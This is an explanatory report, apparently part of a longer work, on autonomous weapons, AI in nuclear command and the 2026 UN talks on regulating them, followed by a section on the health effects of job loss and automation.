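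People have also killed on this scale without autonomous weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes murdered at least half a million people in about a hundred days. But the organisers needed tens of thousands of participants, whom they had to recruit, persuade or frighten. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with enough autonomous weapons would not need their cooperation. This is a better reason for alarm than the low price of drones, but it remains a prediction, since nobody has yet used autonomous weapons to attack a population.

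### What 99% accuracy means in a town

A weapon that hunts for people also has to tell fighters from civilians. Suppose its classifier, the software that sorts people into the two groups, is right 99% of the time about both. An army uses it in a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters and 9,900 are civilians. The classifier correctly flags 99 of the fighters. It also wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, which is another 99 people. If the weapons attack everyone it flags, the share of civilians among the victims is:

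(0.01 × 9,900) / (0.01 × 9,900 + 0.99 × 100) = 99 / 198 = 50%

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease. Healthy people outnumber sick people by so much that even a good test produces many false alarms.

The mix of people affects the share of civilians among those flagged as much as the software does. On a stretch of front with 9,900 fighters and 100 civilians, the same classifier would flag 9,801 fighters and one civilian. In a town with 10 fighters among 10,000 people, 91% of those flagged would be civilians. To reduce that share to a tenth in the original town, the software would have to correctly identify about 99.9% of civilians.

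A soldier who judged the whole town might do worse. If he were right 95% of the time about both groups, he would pick out 95 fighters and 495 civilians. But soldiers tend to look where they already have reason for suspicion, so the people they examine include a higher share of fighters. Cheap software makes it practical to check everybody, which is how scale makes the error problem worse.

Autonomous weapons are also likely to be less accurate in the field than in tests. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* notes that current systems tend to be brittle, meaning they work badly outside the circumstances they were programmed for, and that operators may not notice when this happens. Fighters can take off their uniforms. The law protects them from the moment they surrender or collapse from a wound, but they may look much the same on camera as before. Partly for this reason, the ICRC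 wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

### Libya, Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan

Some claim that the first autonomous attack on people took place in Libya in 2020, but this is unconfirmed. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Tripoli government had hunted retreating fighters the year before with drones and loitering munitions such as the Turkish Kargu-2. The campaign group Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the panel's description of weapons programmed to attack without a data link, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The panel described what the weapons could do, but did not establish that any of them had chosen a target without an operator or that anyone had died as a result. The manufacturer said that an operator has to press a button before the Kargu-2 attacks.

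The evidence from Ukraine has changed quickly. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who had worked in Ukraine's defence ministry, said in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that full autonomy was a long way from the front line. She had written her report partly to correct exaggerated stories about killer robots. A year later she had concluded that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous system in combat, as she discusses in The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*. She told the New York Times that the Zaporizhzhia attack was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Her earlier scepticism makes this judgement more credible.

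The physical evidence for Zaporizhzhia comes from one side of the war. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) reports that Ukraine's military and its investigators examined the wreckage and drew the conclusion. They have an interest in making Russian weapons look frightening, but the missing antennas and readable code give their conclusion some support beyond their word. The evidence for an earlier Ukrainian claim is much weaker, because it rests on the word of a drone developer. *Без оператора і без зв’язку* (Шподарева, 2026) relays a New Scientist interview in which the developer, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, said that autonomous drones had killed soldiers in a test about two years before. If true, this would be the earliest such case in this war.

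Most drones in Ukraine still need a person to choose the target. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but that a human decides whether to use the guidance. According to UNIAN, a military analyst told Business Insider that every system in the field had a human substantially in control. McAuliffe says autonomous drones are a small share of the millions in use.

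In Gaza the dispute is about AI that recommends targets. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported in April 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that staff often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

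Even if the officers' account is entirely right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person approved each target and another person released the bomb. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons excludes such tools. But an officer who has 20 seconds and almost always agrees with the software adds very little judgement. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention would not cover this practice, though the problem of errors in the town also applies to it.

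Drones have killed far more people in Sudan than in Libya, but nothing published so far shows autonomous targeting in Sudan. The UN Human Rights Office counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drone strikes there between January and October 2026 (Bernacchi, 2026, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*). UN investigators estimated that the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary side in the civil war, had recruited between 350 and 2,000 Colombian contractors (allAfrica, *UN Fact-Finding Mission Finds Drone Warfare and External Networks Are Fueling Sudan's*). The contractors' work included operating drones and training fighters, which suggests that the supply of skilled people still limited drone operations. The investigators also verified that the army had used loitering munitions in strikes, but this does not show whether a person or the weapon's software picked the targets.

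### Counting the dead and injured

Researchers can measure much of the harm that drones do. In Sudan, drones caused more than 80% of the civilian deaths that the UN recorded in the first four months of 2026. In Ukraine, short-range drones had killed nearly 400 civilians and wounded over 2,600 by April 2025, according to Goxho (2026). Many of the wounded will need surgery, artificial limbs or years of rehabilitation.

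When strikes destroy hospitals, more people die for lack of treatment, and counts of strike victims don't include them. On 20 March 2026 a drone twice hit the teaching hospital in El Daein, the main referral hospital for East Darfur. KATC's *Sudan's drone war* cites World Health Organization figures of 70 dead and 146 wounded, and reports that the hospital could no longer function. Women with obstructed labour and children with severe malaria in the region had no comparable hospital to go to. In El Obeid, attacks on electricity, fuel and water disrupted hospitals that were already short of oxygen. Amnesty International's *Devastating RSF Drone Strikes On Civilians in El Obeid Should Be Investigated* examined nine strikes in and around the city, which killed 37 civilians. Four hit infrastructure such as the power plant and the main market.

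The psychological harm is harder to attribute to drones. In *‘You cannot hide from a drone strike’*, Princewill (2026) spoke to a man in El Obeid who lost a leg at a water truck station and described running for concrete buildings whenever someone heard a drone. One man's testimony can't show how common such fear is, but surveys can. Fiona Charlson and colleagues pooled surveys from countries at war in 2019 and estimated that about one person in five there has depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or another mental disorder. But their figure covers war as a whole, including hunger, displacement and bereavement.

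None of these figures measures the effect of autonomy. Epidemiologists would want the attributable fraction, the share of deaths or illness that would not occur without a given cause. To calculate it, they would have to know which strikes were autonomous, but death certificates will record only a blast injury. According to a news article, public information often does not establish how far people were involved in an attack. At Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to recover the computer and read its code to find out.

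They would also have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Without autonomous drones, Russia might not have attacked the petrol station, because jamming would have stopped a piloted drone, and the three people would have lived. Or it might have fired a missile and killed more. So even in the best-documented case, nobody can say how many deaths autonomy caused. Landmines, which the ICRC's definition includes, are the exception. Their link to autonomy is clear because they go off when no soldier is there to see who is coming. Mines and leftover explosives still kill or injure around 6,000 people a year, many of them long after the fighting has ended.

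### Sparrow, Arkin and the case for a machine

Some philosophers object to autonomous weapons regardless of how many people the weapons kill. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. Suppose a machine that chooses its own targets massacres soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer could not have predicted the massacre and may have warned that one was possible. The commander did not order it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the weapons do.

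The obvious reply is that the commander is responsible for sending the weapon. The ICRC reads the law this way, holding that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. A commander who launches a drone into a crowded town without being able to predict its behaviour is reckless, as he would be if he shelled the town blind. This reasoning covers most realistic cases, including Zaporizhzhia. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes the remaining case, in which everyone takes reasonable care and the machine still commits an atrocity. Ordinary weapons also go wrong without anyone being to blame, as when a sound missile loses a fin. Sparrow's supporters would answer that a faulty fin does not select a victim. His argument is therefore strongest against machines with much more discretion than a drone that looks for propane tanks.

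According to the argument from dignity, a person should not die because a sensor reading matched a profile. Sparrow later framed the argument in terms of respect, which he thinks a combatant owes even to an enemy and which a machine cannot show. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, accepts the intuition but doubts that it justifies a total ban. Dignity is hard to define, and there is no agreement on a feature that all autonomous weapons share and that always violates it. Killing someone with a landmine or a shell fired from 30 km away is no more respectful than killing them with an autonomous weapon. Kahn prefers restricting how armies use autonomous weapons.

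Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, because a robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, can wait until it is sure, and won't take revenge for a dead friend. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block any shot that would break the laws of war. He doesn't claim that machines can do this yet, and has favoured a moratorium over a ban.

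If Arkin is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, which would be hard to justify on principle. But his argument assumes that commanders want to spare civilians. In Sudan, the UN investigators found that better drones had let both sides strike hospitals, schools and markets far from the fighting. An army that intends to hit a market will not install an ethical governor, and autonomous weapons would replace the soldiers who might have refused to attack. And a machine that made half as many mistakes per strike as a soldier would still kill five times as many civilians by mistake if it carried out ten times as many strikes. No battlefield data yet allow a fair comparison between machines and soldiers.

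### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command is the chain of sensors, communications and people that a state uses to detect an attack and order a launch. A state could use AI in this chain to give early warning, advise leaders or carry out the launch. *Trust and Cooperation* argues that even a system far less intelligent than a person could threaten human existence if people put it in control of something as powerful as nuclear weapons. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot would block sunlight.

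IPPNW's *Nuclear Weapons and AI* calls the integration of AI into nuclear command the start of "a new era of exponential risk to humankind". Its main argument is that technical faults and even the weather have set off false alarms in the past, and people prevented disaster by disregarding protocol. In the best-known case, in September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when satellites indicated five American missiles. He thought a real attack would involve many more, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the sensors.

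False alarms are an even greater problem here than in the example of the town. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any alarm will be false, however accurate the system, and every warning of incoming nuclear missiles so far has been false. Petrov allowed for this, but a program that launched missiles whenever its confidence passed a threshold might not. IPPNW adds that AI speeds up warfare and so leaves leaders less time to think. However, better software might have recognised sunlight on clouds and given Petrov's superiors a more reliable picture. This is a reason to allow AI in early warning, but not to let it launch missiles.

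In July 2026 Nobel laureates and other experts met at the Vatican and issued the Rome Declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026). *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports more than 200 participants, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration demands a treaty on only one use of AI, its use in nuclear command, though it does not rank this against other weapons. It states that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. The treaty would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command to preserve meaningful human control, the disputed standard that a person must understand, limit and be able to stop a weapon's use of force.

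The word "reckless" allows for the cautious use of AI in early warning, whereas IPPNW wants no AI in nuclear command at all. Requiring humans to make the final decision would not be enough by itself. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president with ten minutes to act on an AI's warning could keep that promise and still start a war by mistake.

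Ruth Mitchell, the IPPNW chair who helped to write the 2023 article, said in IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that the integration is already well under way and cannot be reversed, and that the only answer is therefore to eliminate the weapons. Her view is hard to reconcile with her organisation's demand that states keep AI out. Elimination is also a distant prospect. The declaration also asks states to lower alert levels and to stop planning to launch on warning, before any missile has landed. Both steps would give an officer in Petrov's position more time to doubt an alarm, whether it came from an AI or an old satellite.

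## Efforts to prohibit or limit autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The convention's general articles ban very little, and its bans and limits are in separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A state that joins must accept at least two protocols but can choose which ones. Campaigners want a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

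The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can veto a proposal. This rule helps to keep Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel in the talks, because the other parties cannot outvote them. The last kind of weapon the parties banned was blinding lasers, in 1995, and in 2003 they agreed a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* relays The Guardian's statement that they have adopted no new law on weapons in 30 years, which is slightly unfair given the 2003 protocol.

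### Why states could ban blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance, and by 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for export. The ICRC had already brought together eye specialists and weapons experts, who reported that doctors could do very little for this kind of retinal damage. The United States was developing blinding lasers too, but changed its policy weeks before the CCW conference that year. The parties then prohibited lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They left out lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, though these can blind someone by accident.

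Several things made the ban on blinding lasers possible. It concerned a single injury, which doctors could describe and soldiers feared. Armies gave up little, because they could stop the same soldiers with ordinary weapons and keep the lasers they most wanted. Few blinding lasers existed, and no government depended on them for its defence.

Autonomous weapons meet only some of these conditions. They cause no distinctive injury, and armies have a strong reason to want them, because jamming a radio link does not stop them. It helps that they are not yet common. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones have already struck targets independently in some conflicts, but armies have not adopted them widely. As they did with lasers in 1995, states could also ban only the most dangerous autonomous weapons and let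 armies keep those they already rely on, such as the guns that defend warships against missiles. But a sceptic could say that the laser ban succeeded because hardly anyone wanted the weapon, so it is a poor guide to a weapon that many armies want.

### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC and most states that want new rules favour a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, stressed in an interview that the aim is not to ban every weapon with some automation. He thought the risks of a ship's missile defences were relatively limited, because they work at sea against fast objects that sensors can easily identify.

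The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. The second would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to prohibit any weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents a person. The first part of this wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty.

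Armies could use the remaining weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use. An army can lawfully attack a bus while it is carrying soldiers, for example, but the bus might be carrying civilians again by the time a drone finds it. The ICRC has also long called for human supervision of such weapons and for limits on how long they operate and over what area.

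The limit to military objects would have mattered most at Zaporizhzhia, because a petrol station is not military by nature. A ban on targeting people would not have covered a drone that was probably looking for propane tanks. That ban would matter more in a town with few fighters and many civilians, because no weapon would be used to distinguish between them.

An army could object that the ban on targeting people goes too far, since there are few civilians at the front. The ICRC answers that wounded and surrendering soldiers would still be at risk, and that the weapons would not stay at the front. Police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them. The second answer is more persuasive because it applies even if the software becomes very accurate.

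### What the expert group agreed

The CCW parties gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to any party. In 2021 they asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", a mandate that Stop Killer Robots condemned as ambiguous in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. In 2023 they gave it the more definite task of formulating the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

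Delegates discussed the result the following week, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, whereas governments had previously used definitions that suited them. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described a combination of weapons and technology "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group also agreed that existing humanitarian law applies, that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and that people must exercise "control and human judgement" to comply with the law. This phrase looks like a compromise between states that want meaningful human control and the United States, whose policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

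The group could not agree on what this control requires in practice. The draft of July 2026 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects a user could not anticipate and limit. It also required the weapons to be predictable and reliable, and their operation to be traceable. The ICRC had urged states to keep these provisions, but the final report omitted them. The final report also omitted rules on legal reviews after a weapon is modified and on human approval of changes to its targets. A rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature had already been removed from an earlier draft, and the July draft did not ban targeting people.

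Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. According to Шподарева, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike.

Delegations disagreed about what remained in the report. France's delegate said it contained clear prohibitions, Cuba's said the group had deleted them, and the ICRC's said the report mainly restated general principles of existing law. These descriptions are easier to reconcile if the remaining prohibitions are ones that states had already accepted elsewhere.

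### Votes at the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, and large majorities there have backed action. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the first resolution passed in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Later votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, were similar. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports a vote of 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, in November 2024, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, a year later. Stop Killer Robots recorded 163 votes in favour on 29 October 2026.

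The UN General Assembly's requests have become firmer, though the number of supporters has barely changed. In 2025 it asked the CCW parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Anews reported that the ICRC described the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate such an instrument.

A vote for these resolutions does not commit a state to a binding treaty. The United States, for example, voted for the first one, while Russia and India voted against it. Fewer states support more specific commitments. About 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, including 66 CCW parties. Those 66 are slightly more than half of the parties, enough to win a vote but far from consensus.

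### The conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. They wanted the treaty within a year. The United States suggested allowing five years, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

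On the first day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which forced the parties to meet informally. On Thursday its delegates kept demanding changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately wasting time, while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. The conference was due to end on Friday, but The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the talks ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

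The parties then agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The expert group will do the work and recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, but the parties have not committed to making the text law.

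ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding instrument. Their public positions before the conference differed. Russia's delegate had said in September that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The American delegate wanted the experts to work out in more detail how existing law applies, with more meetings each year and subgroups on technical questions. Israel's delegate said little beyond supporting further discussion and insisting that the agreed elements did not settle the instrument's legal form. The American request for more time could reflect a sincere wish for careful drafting or be a more polite way to delay, and the talks up to 2028 should make it clearer which.

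Other governments with large arms industries were also reluctant. According to Antena 3 and Шподарева, the Guardian listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany as opponents of new binding law. But it also reported that European and NATO states supported a new protocol or were open to one, which is hard to reconcile with the list. France, at least, was seeking a mixture of binding and non-binding rules, and its delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations. Some of these governments may not have had to state their own objections because Russia resisted openly.

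Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, said governments had settled for a 14th year of talks.

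Nakamitsu has a point about the mandate, which has progressed. The parties were to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021 and the elements of an instrument in 2023, and now they are to elaborate the instrument itself. But this progress has taken five years, and under the consensus rule any party can still block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026.

### Whether existing law is enough

States that oppose a new treaty often argue that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. On this view, reckless use is already illegal, and a new treaty would not restrain an army that ignores the present rules. A treaty might also prevent law-abiding armies from using machines that, as Arkin hopes, could one day spare civilians. Russia's delegate likewise claimed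 that autonomous weapons could reduce harm.

This argument is strongest against the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the ICRC itself says that such a ban would put into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. But if the law already prohibits these weapons, states that make this argument should have been willing to say so in writing. Instead, the sentence was dropped from the expert group's report, and Brazil's delegate complained that the final text failed to recognise an existing obligation. The states that objected could reply that new wording would start new disputes, such as over how precisely a commander has to anticipate a weapon's effects. That may be true, but it suggests that governments disagree about what existing law forbids, which is a good reason to clarify it.

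The ban on targeting people would be new law. At present, an army may use an autonomous weapon to kill enemy soldiers if a commander judges that the attack will meet the general rules. Outsiders can rarely check this judgement, since they don't know what the commander knew. Compliance with a flat ban would be easier to check, because investigators would only need to establish whether the weapon was targeting people.

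Another gap in humanitarian law is that it applies only to armed conflict, and a riot or protest usually falls below that threshold. A CCW protocol might not fill this gap, because it would also apply to armed conflict. A ruler who used autonomous weapons against demonstrators might therefore violate neither, although the ICRC thinks such use would probably violate human rights law. The ICRC's proposed ban covers the development of these weapons as well as their use, which would make it harder for a police force to obtain them.

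### A treaty without the main producers

Governments have twice avoided the CCW's consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere. In 1996, after the CCW parties had agreed to only modest limits on landmines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, which they signed in December 1997. In February 2007, Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and states adopted a treaty 15 months later. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited the 15-month figure in Geneva when she rejected the American proposal of five years.

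Stop Killer Robots expected a similar process for autonomous weapons after the CCW's 2021 conference, but most governments stayed with the CCW. Even South Africa, which wants a mandate to negotiate, warned in September 2026 against moving the talks elsewhere. The main worry is that the states able to make these weapons would not join. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported that diplomats saw little use in dozens of countries banning weapons they did not make. Singapore's delegate likewise said in September 2026 that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of developing autonomous weapons.

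The landmine treaty seems to have done some good even though the United States, Russia, China and India never joined it. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to roughly 3,500 in 2013, though money for clearance and the end of several wars also helped. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades after 1991. The cluster munition treaty also affected countries that hadn't joined. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making cluster bombs in 2016 and said the political climate had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales.

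War has weakened this restraint. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026. Casualties have also risen again since 2013.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to enforce than one on landmines. Anyone with training can recognise a landmine, but an autonomous drone may differ from a piloted one only in its software. At Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas were a clue that the drones were autonomous, but a drone could carry an antenna and still choose its own target. Treaty members also could not easily cut off the supply of minicomputers, which have many civilian uses. A treaty without the main producers would probably have little effect on the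 war in Ukraine. It could do more to discourage governments that have not yet bought autonomous weapons, and so reduce the market for them.

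## How losing work affects health

Researchers know much more about the health effects of job loss than about those of autonomous weapons or general AI, because people have been losing jobs for as long as governments have recorded deaths. Unemployed people die younger on average than people in work. Unemployment may make people ill, but illness may also cause people to lose their jobs. The doctors' argument holds only if unemployment itself causes much of the difference in lifespan.

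### Unemployment and death

*Losing life and livelihood* (Roelfs, Shor and colleagues, 2011) combined 235 estimates from 42 studies of more than 20 million people in 15 countries, nearly all of them rich. In the estimates that adjusted for age and at least one other factor, unemployed people died at an average rate 63% higher than the comparison group, usually people in work. This is a hazard ratio of 1.63. The ratio was 1.78 for men and 1.37 for women. It was about 1.75 for people under 50 but only 1.25 for those between 50 and 65, perhaps because a layoff matters less to someone about to retire.

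Some researchers think bad habits come first and lead to both unemployment and early death. Roelfs and colleagues call this the "latent sickness hypothesis". The rival "coping hypothesis" is that people start to drink or smoke more because they have lost their jobs. To compare the two, the team checked whether studies that controlled for earlier health or habits found smaller ratios. Controlling for health in general made no significant difference. But the ratio was 24% lower in studies that controlled for habits such as smoking and drinking, which would bring 1.63 down to about 1.24.

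Neither figure is clearly right. Controlling for drinking removes a source of error if a study recorded it before people lost their jobs, but may also remove some of the harm that unemployment did if the study recorded it afterwards. Roelfs and colleagues favour the coping hypothesis, but concede that their method cannot settle the matter. Researchers may also have left unpublished some small studies that found no effect, which would make the average too high. One statistical test showed signs of this, but another did not.

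*Are some populations resilient to recessions?* covers Finns aged 25 to 64 between 1989 and 2007. People outside the workforce, many of whom had left it because they were ill, accounted for 23% of the follow-up time but 61% of the deaths. Because of this selection, counting them all as unemployed would greatly overstate the danger of unemployment. Some of the 42 studies did mix unemployed people with those outside the workforce, and Roelfs and colleagues found that this raised the ratio by 46%.

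### Mass layoffs in Pennsylvania

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by studying people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their health, such as when a steelworks lays off a third of its workers because steel is not selling. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) used this approach to study men in Pennsylvania. From a 5% sample of the state's workers, they selected men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted men as laid off if they left between 1980 and 1986, when their firm's workforce had fallen at least 30% below its peak. They then used national death records to follow these men until 2006.

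In the year after a layoff, the men's death rate was 50–100% higher than that of similar men who had not been laid off. The difference shrank quickly, but 20 years later it was still 10–15%. If it lasted for the rest of his life, a man laid off at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less. The effect was small for men close to retirement.

A shrinking firm could still lay off its sickest workers first, so Sullivan and von Wachter also compared the entire workforces of shrinking firms, including the men who stayed, with those of other firms. The choice of whom to lay off cannot change the death rate of the whole workforce, and the results agreed with the main finding. The effect also remained when they allowed for differences between industries and between firms, so unhealthy workplaces are unlikely to explain it.

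This is the best evidence that losing a job can kill, but it comes from men with long service in a state where the recession of the early 1980s was severe, and Sullivan and von Wachter think their estimate may be somewhat too high for the average layoff. European studies of similar design have produced mixed results. Swedish men who lost their jobs when workplaces closed had a higher death rate for up to four years, while a Finnish study found no increase. *Unemployment and health* (2023), a meta-analysis, also cites two studies that found no harm to either mental or physical health.

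The 10–15% long-term increase is much smaller than the 63% in Roelfs and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the Pennsylvanian men had presumably found other work long before the 20 years were up. The meta-analysis compares people who were unemployed at the time of a survey with people who were not, so it includes more people who could not find work at all.

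### Depression and going back to work

Mental health changes faster than death rates, so researchers can see what happens when people find work again. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* combines 38 studies that followed people over time. Unemployed people had more symptoms of mental illness than employed people, by 0.19 standard deviations. The average unemployed person had more symptoms than about 58% of employed people, compared with 50% if there had been no difference. When people found jobs, their symptoms fell by a similar amount or slightly more.

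The recovery is some evidence against selection, because a lifelong tendency to depression would not disappear with a new job. But people who are already recovering may also find it easier to get one. The reviewers rated the certainty of their evidence as low. Paul and Moser (2009) had concluded more confidently, in *Unemployment impairs mental health*, that unemployment causes distress and that distressed people are only slightly more likely to lose a job or fail to find one. They found an average difference of 0.51 standard deviations between unemployed and employed people, but it came mainly from studies that surveyed people only once, which can't show whether the distress or the unemployment came first.

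Workers who fear losing their jobs later develop symptoms of depression at least as often as unemployed people do. A wave of layoffs, or a widespread belief that one is coming, could therefore affect the health of many more people than lose their jobs.

### Industrial robots and American deaths

Recessions and bad management cause most mass layoffs, and automation could have different effects. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) studied industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007. It predicted each area's exposure to robots from the industries the area already had and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe. Simply comparing places with many and few robots would not work, because a struggling factory might both buy robots and lay people off. A town that made car parts would have high predicted exposure even if its own factories were doing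 well.

They found that robots raised the death rate of men and women aged 45 to 54. Deaths from drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease rose, although the pattern varied by age and sex. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to eight more deaths per 100,000 men of that age and four more per 100,000 women. *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, a brief by Venkataramani, Bair and O'Brien for the US Social Security Administration, estimates that automation can account for 12% of the rise in overdose deaths over the period.

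The effect on men is surprisingly large. *You have been terminated* cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 180 to 340 jobs per 100,000 people. If the losses fell evenly across the population, eight more deaths per 100,000 men would mean one extra death a year for every 20 to 40 men who lost a job. About one American man in 180 of that age normally died each year, so the men who lost their jobs would have been dying at five to nine times the usual rate, a far larger increase than any of the other studies found.

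One possible explanation is that job losses were concentrated among middle-aged men. Another is that robots also harmed people who kept their jobs, because wages fell and whole towns declined. The estimate may also be too high, because other things were happening to the same towns. *Causes of Excess Deaths in the US Compared With Other High-Income Countries* mentions loss of manufacturing jobs and automation, but also the overprescription of opioid painkillers from the late 1990s. The team also found, puzzlingly, that robots raised overdose deaths more in states where doctors prescribed fewer opioids. One would expect unemployment to be most dangerous where the drugs were easiest to get.

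Robots also benefit health. American factories that used more of them had fewer injuries. In Germany, where robots did not significantly reduce employment or wages, they did not harm workers' mental health either. This suggests that the harm to health in the United States came from lost jobs and lower wages, and that other countries could avoid it.

### Money, drink and the village of Marienthal

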